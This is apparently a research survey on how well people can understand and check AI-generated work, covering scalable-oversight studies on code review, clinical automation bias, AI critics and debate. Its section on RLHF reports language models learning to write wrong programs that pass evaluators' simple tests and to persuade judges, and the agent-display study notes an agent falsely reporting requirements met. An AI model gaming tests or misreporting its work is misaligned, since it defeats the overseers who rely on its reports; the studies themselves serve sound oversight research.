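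The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) considers it a truism of biology that such mysteries exist. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects minds to have similar limits. Rats, for instance, cannot learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however much they are trained. He argues, against Deutsch, that endless progress can still leave some things unexplained, just as the whole numbers go on forever but do not include all the real numbers.

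Chomsky is right that endless progress would not make people universal explainers, but this does not prove that there are any mysteries. The comparison with bodies is weaker than it looks, because people cannot grow wings but have built aeroplanes. Chomsky himself notes that people with instruments can sometimes navigate as well as ants and bees. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) raises the possibility that mathematics is deeply limited because people formulate it in human language. Such a limit would be hard to detect, since people would have to use the same language to describe what they were missing.

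The history of physics in Chomsky's *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) bears more directly on the use of AI solutions. Newton's law of gravity predicted the motions of the planets, but Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space. Galileo had accepted an explanation only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way. According to Chomsky, scientists after Newton gave up hope of an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories about it. They could check and use the law without the kind of understanding Galileo had wanted. Today a physicist can explain orbits with the law, adapt it to satellites and say where it stops working, and few people would deny that this is understanding. An idea that seems incomprehensible to one generation may therefore become ordinary to a later one, partly because people change what they expect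 from an explanation.

### Explanations too long to read

An explanation may also be out of reach because it is too long, even if every step is easy. A person who read one line a second, day and night for 80 years, would read about 2.5 billion lines. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) ask whether the shortest proof of Goldbach's conjecture would still belong to human mathematics if it had 10^100 lines, and they leave the question open.

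They also describe a case in which every proof has to be long. It concerns a consistent formal system that is rich enough for arithmetic, and the statement that this system contains no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than *k* symbols. The statement can be short even if *k* is enormous. The logician Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of its shortest proof within the system grows at least as fast as the square root of *k*, whatever definitions people add. If *k* is 10^200, the proof needs on the order of 10^100 symbols. However, someone who already accepts that the system is consistent can see at once that it contains no proof of 0 = 1 of any length. A change of framework can therefore make an impossibly long explanation short, as Deutsch might expect, but in this case it requires accepting an assumption that the system cannot prove.

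Machines can deal with longer explanations than people can, but they also have limits. Suppose an engineer wants to show that no setting of 30 switches satisfies a list of conditions, and the only way is to try all of the roughly one billion settings. A computer might finish in seconds, but a person who tried one a second would need 34 years. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings, too many for either. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe even faster growth. If each step combines every pair of statements from the step before, ten statements become 100, then 10,000, and about 10^32 after five steps. They expect AI systems to leave parts of mathematics unexplored for this reason.

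The limit therefore matters most for solutions that a machine can find but a person cannot follow. In the case of the 30 switches, though, it is unclear what the person fails to understand. If the only reason the conditions cannot be met is that each of the billion settings fails separately, a faster mind could read the whole list of failures but would have no better explanation.

### Surveyability and epistemic opacity

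In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was a proof in the traditional sense. He thought that a traditional proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through and follow all of it. In his view, this proof had a gap, which its creators had filled with the result of a well-designed experiment. Secco and Pereira (2017) return to Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments and argue that it can dissolve some of the supposed problems.

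Following a proof from start to finish can convince a reader that the theorem is true and also show why. Proof assistants can now provide much of the assurance that a theorem is true, but they may do little to help a mathematician understand why it is.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, introduced a related idea for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know everything about it that matters for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if they could never know all of this, given the kind of being they are. Bun's new code is probably opaque to Sumner in the first sense, but not necessarily the second.

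An AI system's opacity matters little when its solution comes with a certificate that lets people check it. But if the system recommends a drug dose without giving reasons a doctor can check, the doctor has to rely on trials or on the system's past record.

### Can a community understand what no member does?

People already rely on many things they cannot check themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each had to trust colleagues who had the relevant evidence. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or a community can know something that none of its members knows.

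It is harder to say whether a community can also understand such a thing, because a person can accept a conclusion on trust without learning the reasons for it. But a group can sometimes do together what one person who understands can do alone. One physicist can explain the detector, another can adapt the analysis, and a third can say at which energies the method fails. If they know whom to ask and somebody sees how the parts fit together, it seems reasonable to say the group understands the experiment. Storey's students lacked this shared understanding of their program.

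Checking a proof is easier to divide among people than understanding it. Ten mathematicians could each take a tenth of a long proof and confirm that it follows from the earlier parts. Together they would have established the theorem, even if none of them could say why the overall strategy works. The physicists Hardwig described depended on one another but could question the colleague responsible for each part of the work, whereas if an AI system did a part, there may be nobody who knows the reasons for it.

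### Understanding as compression

A long solution may become understandable if someone can rewrite it using fewer, larger concepts. A single chunk in working memory can be a concept that took years to learn. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) relates this to a proven result in learning theory that a learner who can describe data in fewer bits will generalise better.

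Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, applies the idea to AI-written proofs, after complaints that some of OpenAI's proofs gave no insight. He wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a program, and his software replaced familiar patterns in a program with names from a library, in the hope that the shorter version would be easier to understand. He suggests that a hard proof may likewise have an equivalent version that is easier to follow. As a rough measure of comprehensibility, he uses the proof's length when it can draw on a shared library of definitions and theorems. An AI system can make a proof needlessly long by repeating an argument instead of stating it once and naming it.

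Aksenov and colleagues measured how much space such names save in MathLib, a library of about 460,000 definitions, theorems and other entries written for Lean. They counted the tokens (words and symbols) in each entry, then calculated its full length with every name replaced by its definition, down to basic terms. For example, if one name stands for 40 basic terms and another for 100, an entry that uses the first twice and the second once has a full length of 180. Typical entries had about 50 to 120 tokens, however many layers of earlier definitions they depended on. The full length roughly doubled with each layer, and the greatest full length was about 10^104 basic terms.

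Aksenov and colleagues compare this pattern with two mathematical models. The first is like counting, where order doesn't matter. With symbols for one, ten, a hundred and so on up to 100,000, a person can write 999,999 using nine of each symbol, or 54 in total, instead of 999,999 strokes. In the second model, order matters, as in a string of letters. There are so many possible strings that even a fairly large set of names shortens most of them by no more than a constant factor. MathLib fits the first model better. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny, unusually compressible part of all possible mathematics.

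The MathLib data do not show that compression makes a proof understandable, because they cover the library and not its readers. MathLib also contains only what people chose to write down. One seven-token entry stands for about 10^48 basic terms, but it means little to a newcomer who has not learned the concepts behind it. An AI system could also shorten a proof by inventing 500 definitions that would take a mathematician years to learn.

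### Evidence that would count against this view

If compression explains understanding, shorter versions should usually be easier to understand, but some are not. Cole's multiplication is very short and explains little, although perhaps there is little more to explain. Zip files are a more serious problem for this view. They replace repeated strings with references to earlier copies, much as Letovsky proposes to remove repetition from proofs, but people cannot read the result. Teachers also make explanations longer by adding examples. Compression probably helps only when the new names stand for concepts that people can learn and use elsewhere. Letovsky acknowledges that there may be criteria besides size.

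An experiment could give some mathematicians an AI system's original proof and others a version rewritten with reusable concepts. Both groups would explain the proof, adapt it to a similar problem and say where it stops working. If the rewritten version repeatedly gave no advantage, even to readers who knew its concepts, that would be strong evidence against the compression view.

The dispute between Deutsch and Chomsky is harder to test, because Deutsch can say that people who fail to understand something need more time, and Chomsky can say that anything they come to understand was never a mystery. Deutsch's view would be somewhat weaker if an AI system reliably solved a type of problem and spent years trying to teach its method, but no expert learned to explain or adapt it. Even then, the teaching might be at fault. We also can't tell from any of these arguments how many current AI solutions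 have short explanations in familiar concepts, or how long people would take to learn any unfamiliar concepts they need.

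## Experiments: people looking for errors in AI work on their own

Researchers measure how often people miss an AI system's mistakes by asking them to review its work with roughly the tools an ordinary user would have. Some researchers plant errors in the work. Others let the system make its own errors and find them by comparing its answers with known correct ones.

### Silent defects in AI-written programs

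Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to oversee an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Six described themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate programmers and seven as advanced. All of them could read and change the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. They could hand in a program only after it passed some automatic checks, and they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

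Each participant received six programs, two of which were correct. Two others had an obvious error that made the checks fail, and a comment explaining the problem. The last two had a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. The order of the three types varied between participants. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks.

Participants readily identified the obvious errors, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, a miss rate of 61%. The rate varied widely between defects.

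| What the program should do | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Report each machine's current status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
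| Order a waiting list | Uses a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Work out what members owe | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

The overall figure therefore depends as much on the choice of defects as on the participants. Without the refund task, they would have fixed 32% of the defects instead of 39%, and without the class times, 46%.

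Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have evaluated the work, and the researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do, such as reading code, running tests or going back to the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. A participant could do well on the first two and still submit a faulty program.

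### Why running tests did not expose the defects

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than rely on the automatic checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work.

The refund task shows why this was not enough. Suppose a gym charges a member $50 and later refunds it. The member owes nothing, but the faulty program reports a debt of $50. The program handles ordinary and cancelled charges correctly, so only a test that includes a refund can reveal the error, and the participant has to think of refunds before running it.

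In 34 of the 43 failures, participants produced no evidence that could have revealed the defect. In six of these they relied on the required checks alone, in 23 they made only general checks, and in five they tested for a plausible problem that the program did not have. In another five, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the result meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

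Someone therefore has to understand the task well enough to choose the right tests. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not mix capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and saw the program fail. Another asked the agent to write the tests and then ran them. That can work, but if the agent has misread a requirement, its tests may repeat the mistake.

Participants improved after they saw their first results. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although they made additional checks about equally often in both. In the second round, their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results of those checks better. Practice and the discovery that the tasks contained traps may each explain some of this improvement.

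### Why confidence stayed high

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. In the first round, their mean confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, after they had learned how they did, the figures were 4.22 and 3.94.

A likely reason is that participants who had fixed the defect and those who had never noticed it both ended up with a program that passed every check they could think of. One participant told the researchers that when the tests and the automatic checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." A supervisor would therefore have learned very little by asking participants how sure they were.

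Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. People who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low.

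Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Repairing a defect itself takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped on the other tasks. Participants also spent a larger share of their time on the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict whether someone would succeed.

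An obvious error may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious error, and 1 of 11 when they had seen a correct program in between. Only six people were in the group that saw a correct program in between, so the true difference could easily be much smaller.

### Earlier research on automation

Psychologists had seen people relax after a run of successes long before AI systems wrote programs. In the 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and others found that reliable automated equipment made the people monitoring it worse at noticing its failures. In a 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that such complacency appears when monitoring competes with other tasks for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

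*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause in clinical work. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Missing a silent defect resembles an omission error, because nothing on the screen prompted the participant to look further. Medical experiments mostly test for commission errors, by giving doctors a wrong recommendation.

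### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan. The same team reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult their usual sources and recommendations from OpenAI's language model ChatGPT-4o.

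Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted mistakes into three of the six recommendations. The mistakes were meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but recognisable to a trained doctor. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers, giving credit for reasoning as well as diagnosis.

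The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the groups scored equally well on those patients, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

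But the trial compared wrong advice only with right advice, so some of the gap could come from right advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how well people do without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that measured this baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it, so in that study the advice did mislead people.

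The trial also cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every participant had taken it. It shows only that people could still be misled by the AI's errors after the training. A later trial used the same method with 72 physicians and a newer model to test whether warning signals help. The signals raised scores somewhat.

People also seem to defer more to an AI system when they see its suggestion before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research at Columbia University. The researchers had expected this of laypeople but also found it among physicians.

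### Mammograms and the effect of experience

The best-known experiment of this kind in medicine dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. No AI system was involved. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to make the product seem reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design and results.

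When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and even the very experienced only 45.5%. Some of these errors might have happened without any suggestion, since the radiologists also made mistakes when the suggestion was right.

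A more recent simulation found a smaller effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports 300 assessments of breast images by radiologists in training, half with a correct risk estimate and half with a deliberately wrong one. Ratings were correct 72.7% of the time with correct estimates and 62.0% with wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for decisions about what to do next, which were correct 84.0% of the time with correct estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Much of the decline came from trainees in their early years, while more advanced trainees did about equally well with either kind of estimate.

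These results agree with those for programmers. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Knowing the subject seems to help people catch errors more than knowing the tool does, though the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

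### Wrong answers that training made more convincing

Unlike a planted error, a real AI system may change in response to its reviewers, because developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers receive higher predicted ratings. If people tend to approve a certain type of mistake, the model may learn to make it.

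Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using errors that small language models had made themselves. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge answers to questions about a long text. Each question had two possible answers. The model argued for one, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide whether it was correct. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs written by the models. They had ten minutes for each program and could run tests.

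Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved of their work more often. For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model to score highly with a predictor built for this task and another to score highly with a general one. The miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first predictor and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. With the first predictor, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers overall, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

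Their effort had not dropped. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540). Correct judgements also earned them more money. But they more often said they were completely certain of wrong answers. They were more cautious with programs, where the increase was mostly in ratings of 75% confidence.

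The programs show how this could happen. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Wen and colleagues imitated these evaluators by rewarding the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests available. Wrong programs had typically failed an evaluator's first test, but after this training they could pass all three to five that the evaluator wrote. In one example, the evaluator caught the wrong program from before training, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the one from after training, which passed only 26.8%. The later programs were also harder to read, so people depended even more on their tests.

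Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of this result. During training on the questions, the software cut the texts so short that the model usually could not have known the right answer. The model that predicted ratings never saw the text, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these bugs in one of the experiments and used a newer model, accuracy rose along with the predicted ratings. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The original team replied that cutting texts short in this way is common, and that real evaluators often have no time to consult a long text either.

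The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It matters less for the programs, where the software cut about 30% of the task descriptions and Chandna and colleagues doubted that the flaws explained most of the effect. Evaluators with a few minutes and an incentive to be right still accepted about half to two-thirds of the wrong solutions from models trained to win approval, whatever made those solutions persuasive.

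### How laboratory conditions affect the results

Short time limits probably make people look worse at finding errors than they would be at work. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, participants had three minutes, but the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The short programs in *Looks Fine to Me* probably make people look better than they would be at work, because each task involved a single function that a participant could read in full. Someone who reviews thousands of lines has many more places to miss an error.

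People also tend to miss more errors when the stakes are low. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that a serious one would have deserved more checking. But higher stakes help only if people know what to check. Wen's evaluators missed many errors even though they were paying attention.

Errors were far more common in these experiments than most users would tolerate. Four of every six programs were faulty, as were half of the recommendations given to one group of physicians and 12 of the last 40 suggestions about mammograms. Frequent errors probably keep people alert, so the experiments may understate how often people miss rare ones, as the studies of visual search suggest. Even if people missed a larger share of rare errors, fewer errors would reach users. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the programs had silent defects and participants missed 61%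 of these defects. At those rates, about 20 of every 100 programs would get through with a silent defect. If two programs in 100 had such defects and reviewers missed 80% of them, fewer than two would get through.

Students and beginners miss more errors than specialists would, so their results understate how many errors a team of experienced engineers would find. These results may be a better guide to cases where an AI system produces something outside everyone's experience, because experts then have less knowledge to draw on.

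The choice of planted errors can make people seem worse or better at finding errors than they are. Researchers who want a demanding test plant subtle mistakes, while AI systems also make clumsy ones, which people would catch more often. But researchers can plant only errors that somebody is able to recognise, so these experiments leave out mistakes that no available expert would find and overestimate how well people can check the hardest solutions.

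Participants also had the materials they needed, since they could run the program, reread the text or look up the disease. Reviewers of AI-generated research often have less. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but they had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only 38%. Without these, a reviewer may be unable to find an error that a participant in an experiment could have found by running one more test.

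## Experiments: people checking AI work with help from AI

People miss many errors when they check AI work on their own, so researchers have tried giving them a second AI system as a helper. The helper may criticise the work, look up facts, argue for an answer or summarise what another system did. To see whether the helper is useful, researchers need to compare aided reviewers both with people who check the same work unaided and with the AI system alone. The second comparison matters because aided reviewers can do better than unaided ones and still be less accurate than the system alone. If a system is right 75% of the time, a reviewer who accepts all its answers will also be right 75% of the time.

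### AI critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI described language models that write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. The critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries that others had made misleading on purpose.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a similar model to find errors in programs. The model caught more errors than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real errors as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

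A good critique saves the reviewer from searching for errors. Some programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed a billing error because they never thought of testing a refund. If a critic had suggested it, they would only have had to run a one-minute test. Critiques help most when the reviewer can confirm them directly. If the critic says that a legal argument overlooks an exception, for example, the reviewer still has to know whether the exception applies.

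### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Early experiments on debate with human judges used difficult questions about long stories. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a story write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole story were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. A second round of counter-arguments did not help either. Judges did improve when they saw only excerpts that the writers had selected from the story.

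Later experiments had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people who had read the story argued over several rounds before a judge who could see only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they had a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were then right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor any help.

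The later debaters could answer each other, and software confirmed that their quotations from the story were genuine. Judges could therefore trust the quotations, and an opponent could point out what a quotation left out. But anyone who had read the story could have answered many of the questions without a debate. So these experiments show that debate can make up for missing information, but not that it can help people who have the information and lack the ability to evaluate it, such as a patient who has a complete medical file but can't judge a diagnosis.

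### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task in which people and the AI system could both search the web. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Three trained raters had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the correct answer.

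The AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 remaining runs ended in a verdict of "accurate", the confidence was 60%.

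The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people without its help were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the people who had rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. But the fact-checker did much worse when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Jain and colleagues therefore used the majority vote for these 280 sentences and the fact-checker's verdict for the other 1,638. This got about 30 more sentences right and raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

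This method also limits what people can contribute, because no person reviews the sentences on which the fact-checker is more confident. By these figures, it was wrong about roughly 125 of them. Even perfect reviewers of the other 280 sentences could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the benefit, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

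### Why evidence helped more than explanations and verdicts

The researchers then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They compared an unaided control group with nine groups that saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Each group had about 72 people. The table gives results for the same 280 sentences, but these are now based on individual answers instead of majority votes.

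| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) | 69.8% |

People who saw the explanation and verdict did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, and the group's overall accuracy was not reliably better than the control group's. Quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

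The fact-checker can find good evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. For example, it may find a page that gives the correct date of a treaty but misread the date. Someone who sees only the quotation may read it correctly, whereas someone who also sees a confident explanation may adopt the mistake. The quotations were also guaranteed to match the web pages, so people had less to take on trust. But finding the right page is often most of the work in checking a fact, so a list of quotations would probably help less with a problem that depends mainly on reasoning.

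Another group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This simple form of debate did not make people over-rely on the AI, but it also did not help them when the AI was right, and their accuracy was 64.9%. The two outputs together were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored them.

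When the researchers collected more ratings from people who were shown quotations, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's more confident verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the study. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. This suggests that help designed for beginners can become useless or harmful as they gain skill.

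### Starting from the AI's answer

In many workplaces, a reviewer already knows the AI's answer and expects it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments under these conditions in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered, questioned a language model, and then answered again. The researchers had asked the model the same questions before the experiment, and it had answered three of each person's four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's earlier answers.

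Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before they questioned the model. They ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The arguments did seem to help on the questions where the model had been wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main comparison.

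They also examined 72 conversations in which people answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people noticed that the model contradicted itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions is sensible when a model makes careless mistakes, but it would fail if the mistakes were consistent with each other.

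For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers and gave each 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Neither group was more accurate on average than if it had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

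Research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any claim leading to it. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both sentences began with the same words, so confirming that these words meant "At the funeral, I" verified part of the AI's explanation but didn't help participants tell which sentence was right.

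Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the AI's answers moved the scores of both weak and strong participants closer to the AI's own accuracy. The group is too small to settle this, and its members were not randomly assigned.

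The list of questions may have failed because the questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. In the first part of the experiment, people with the list did slightly worse than those without it. This difference disappeared after the researchers changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer.

These results also cast doubt on an earlier experiment by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, a strategy that stops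 helping once the model can answer every question that they can. Another possible explanation is that people had longer conversations about the harder questions.

### Displays of what an agent did

When an AI agent completes a task by visiting many websites, a reviewer may have to read pages of recorded actions and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked for better ways to display this record. They ran three studies with an agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

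In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of the agent's actions in order, a short text whose statements linked to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and any assumptions the agent had made. People detected 39% of the wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. These figures are only suggestive, because each summary came with different tasks. With all three, people often accepted a wrong result because the agent's method looked reasonable, though an agent with a reasonable method can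 still make mistakes such as misreading a price.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that combined the list with links to the full record, and compared it with the ordinary display. Each of the 12 participants judged four results with each display. They made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong results with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right results. With the new display, participants caught errors faster (in 230 seconds on average, compared with 271) but were more confident when they missed one (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). With so few participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

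Confidence may have risen partly because the list repeated the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the list by hand, but they gave a requirement a green tick even if the agent had falsely reported meeting it. The new display therefore made the record easier to search but gave no independent evidence about the result. Participants who thought the list was incomplete, or wanted a search engine to check for missing information, had noticed a real weakness.

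### Debates about facts people may already have wrong

Two newer experiments tested whether debate can correct a judge's existing beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Human judges became 6.9% more accurate after a debate between two AI systems, and 1.3% less accurate after hearing from a single AI adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five conditions. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Someone who believes this will probably also misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. In the debates, two copies of the language model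 Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who had a single adviser, who was as likely to defend the false claim as the true one. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of its gain would have occurred if the judges had guessed at random after the debates. With about 100 people per condition, its final score is also not clearly better than chance. The result is encouraging because the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, although they presumably knew much more about the subjects than the judges did.

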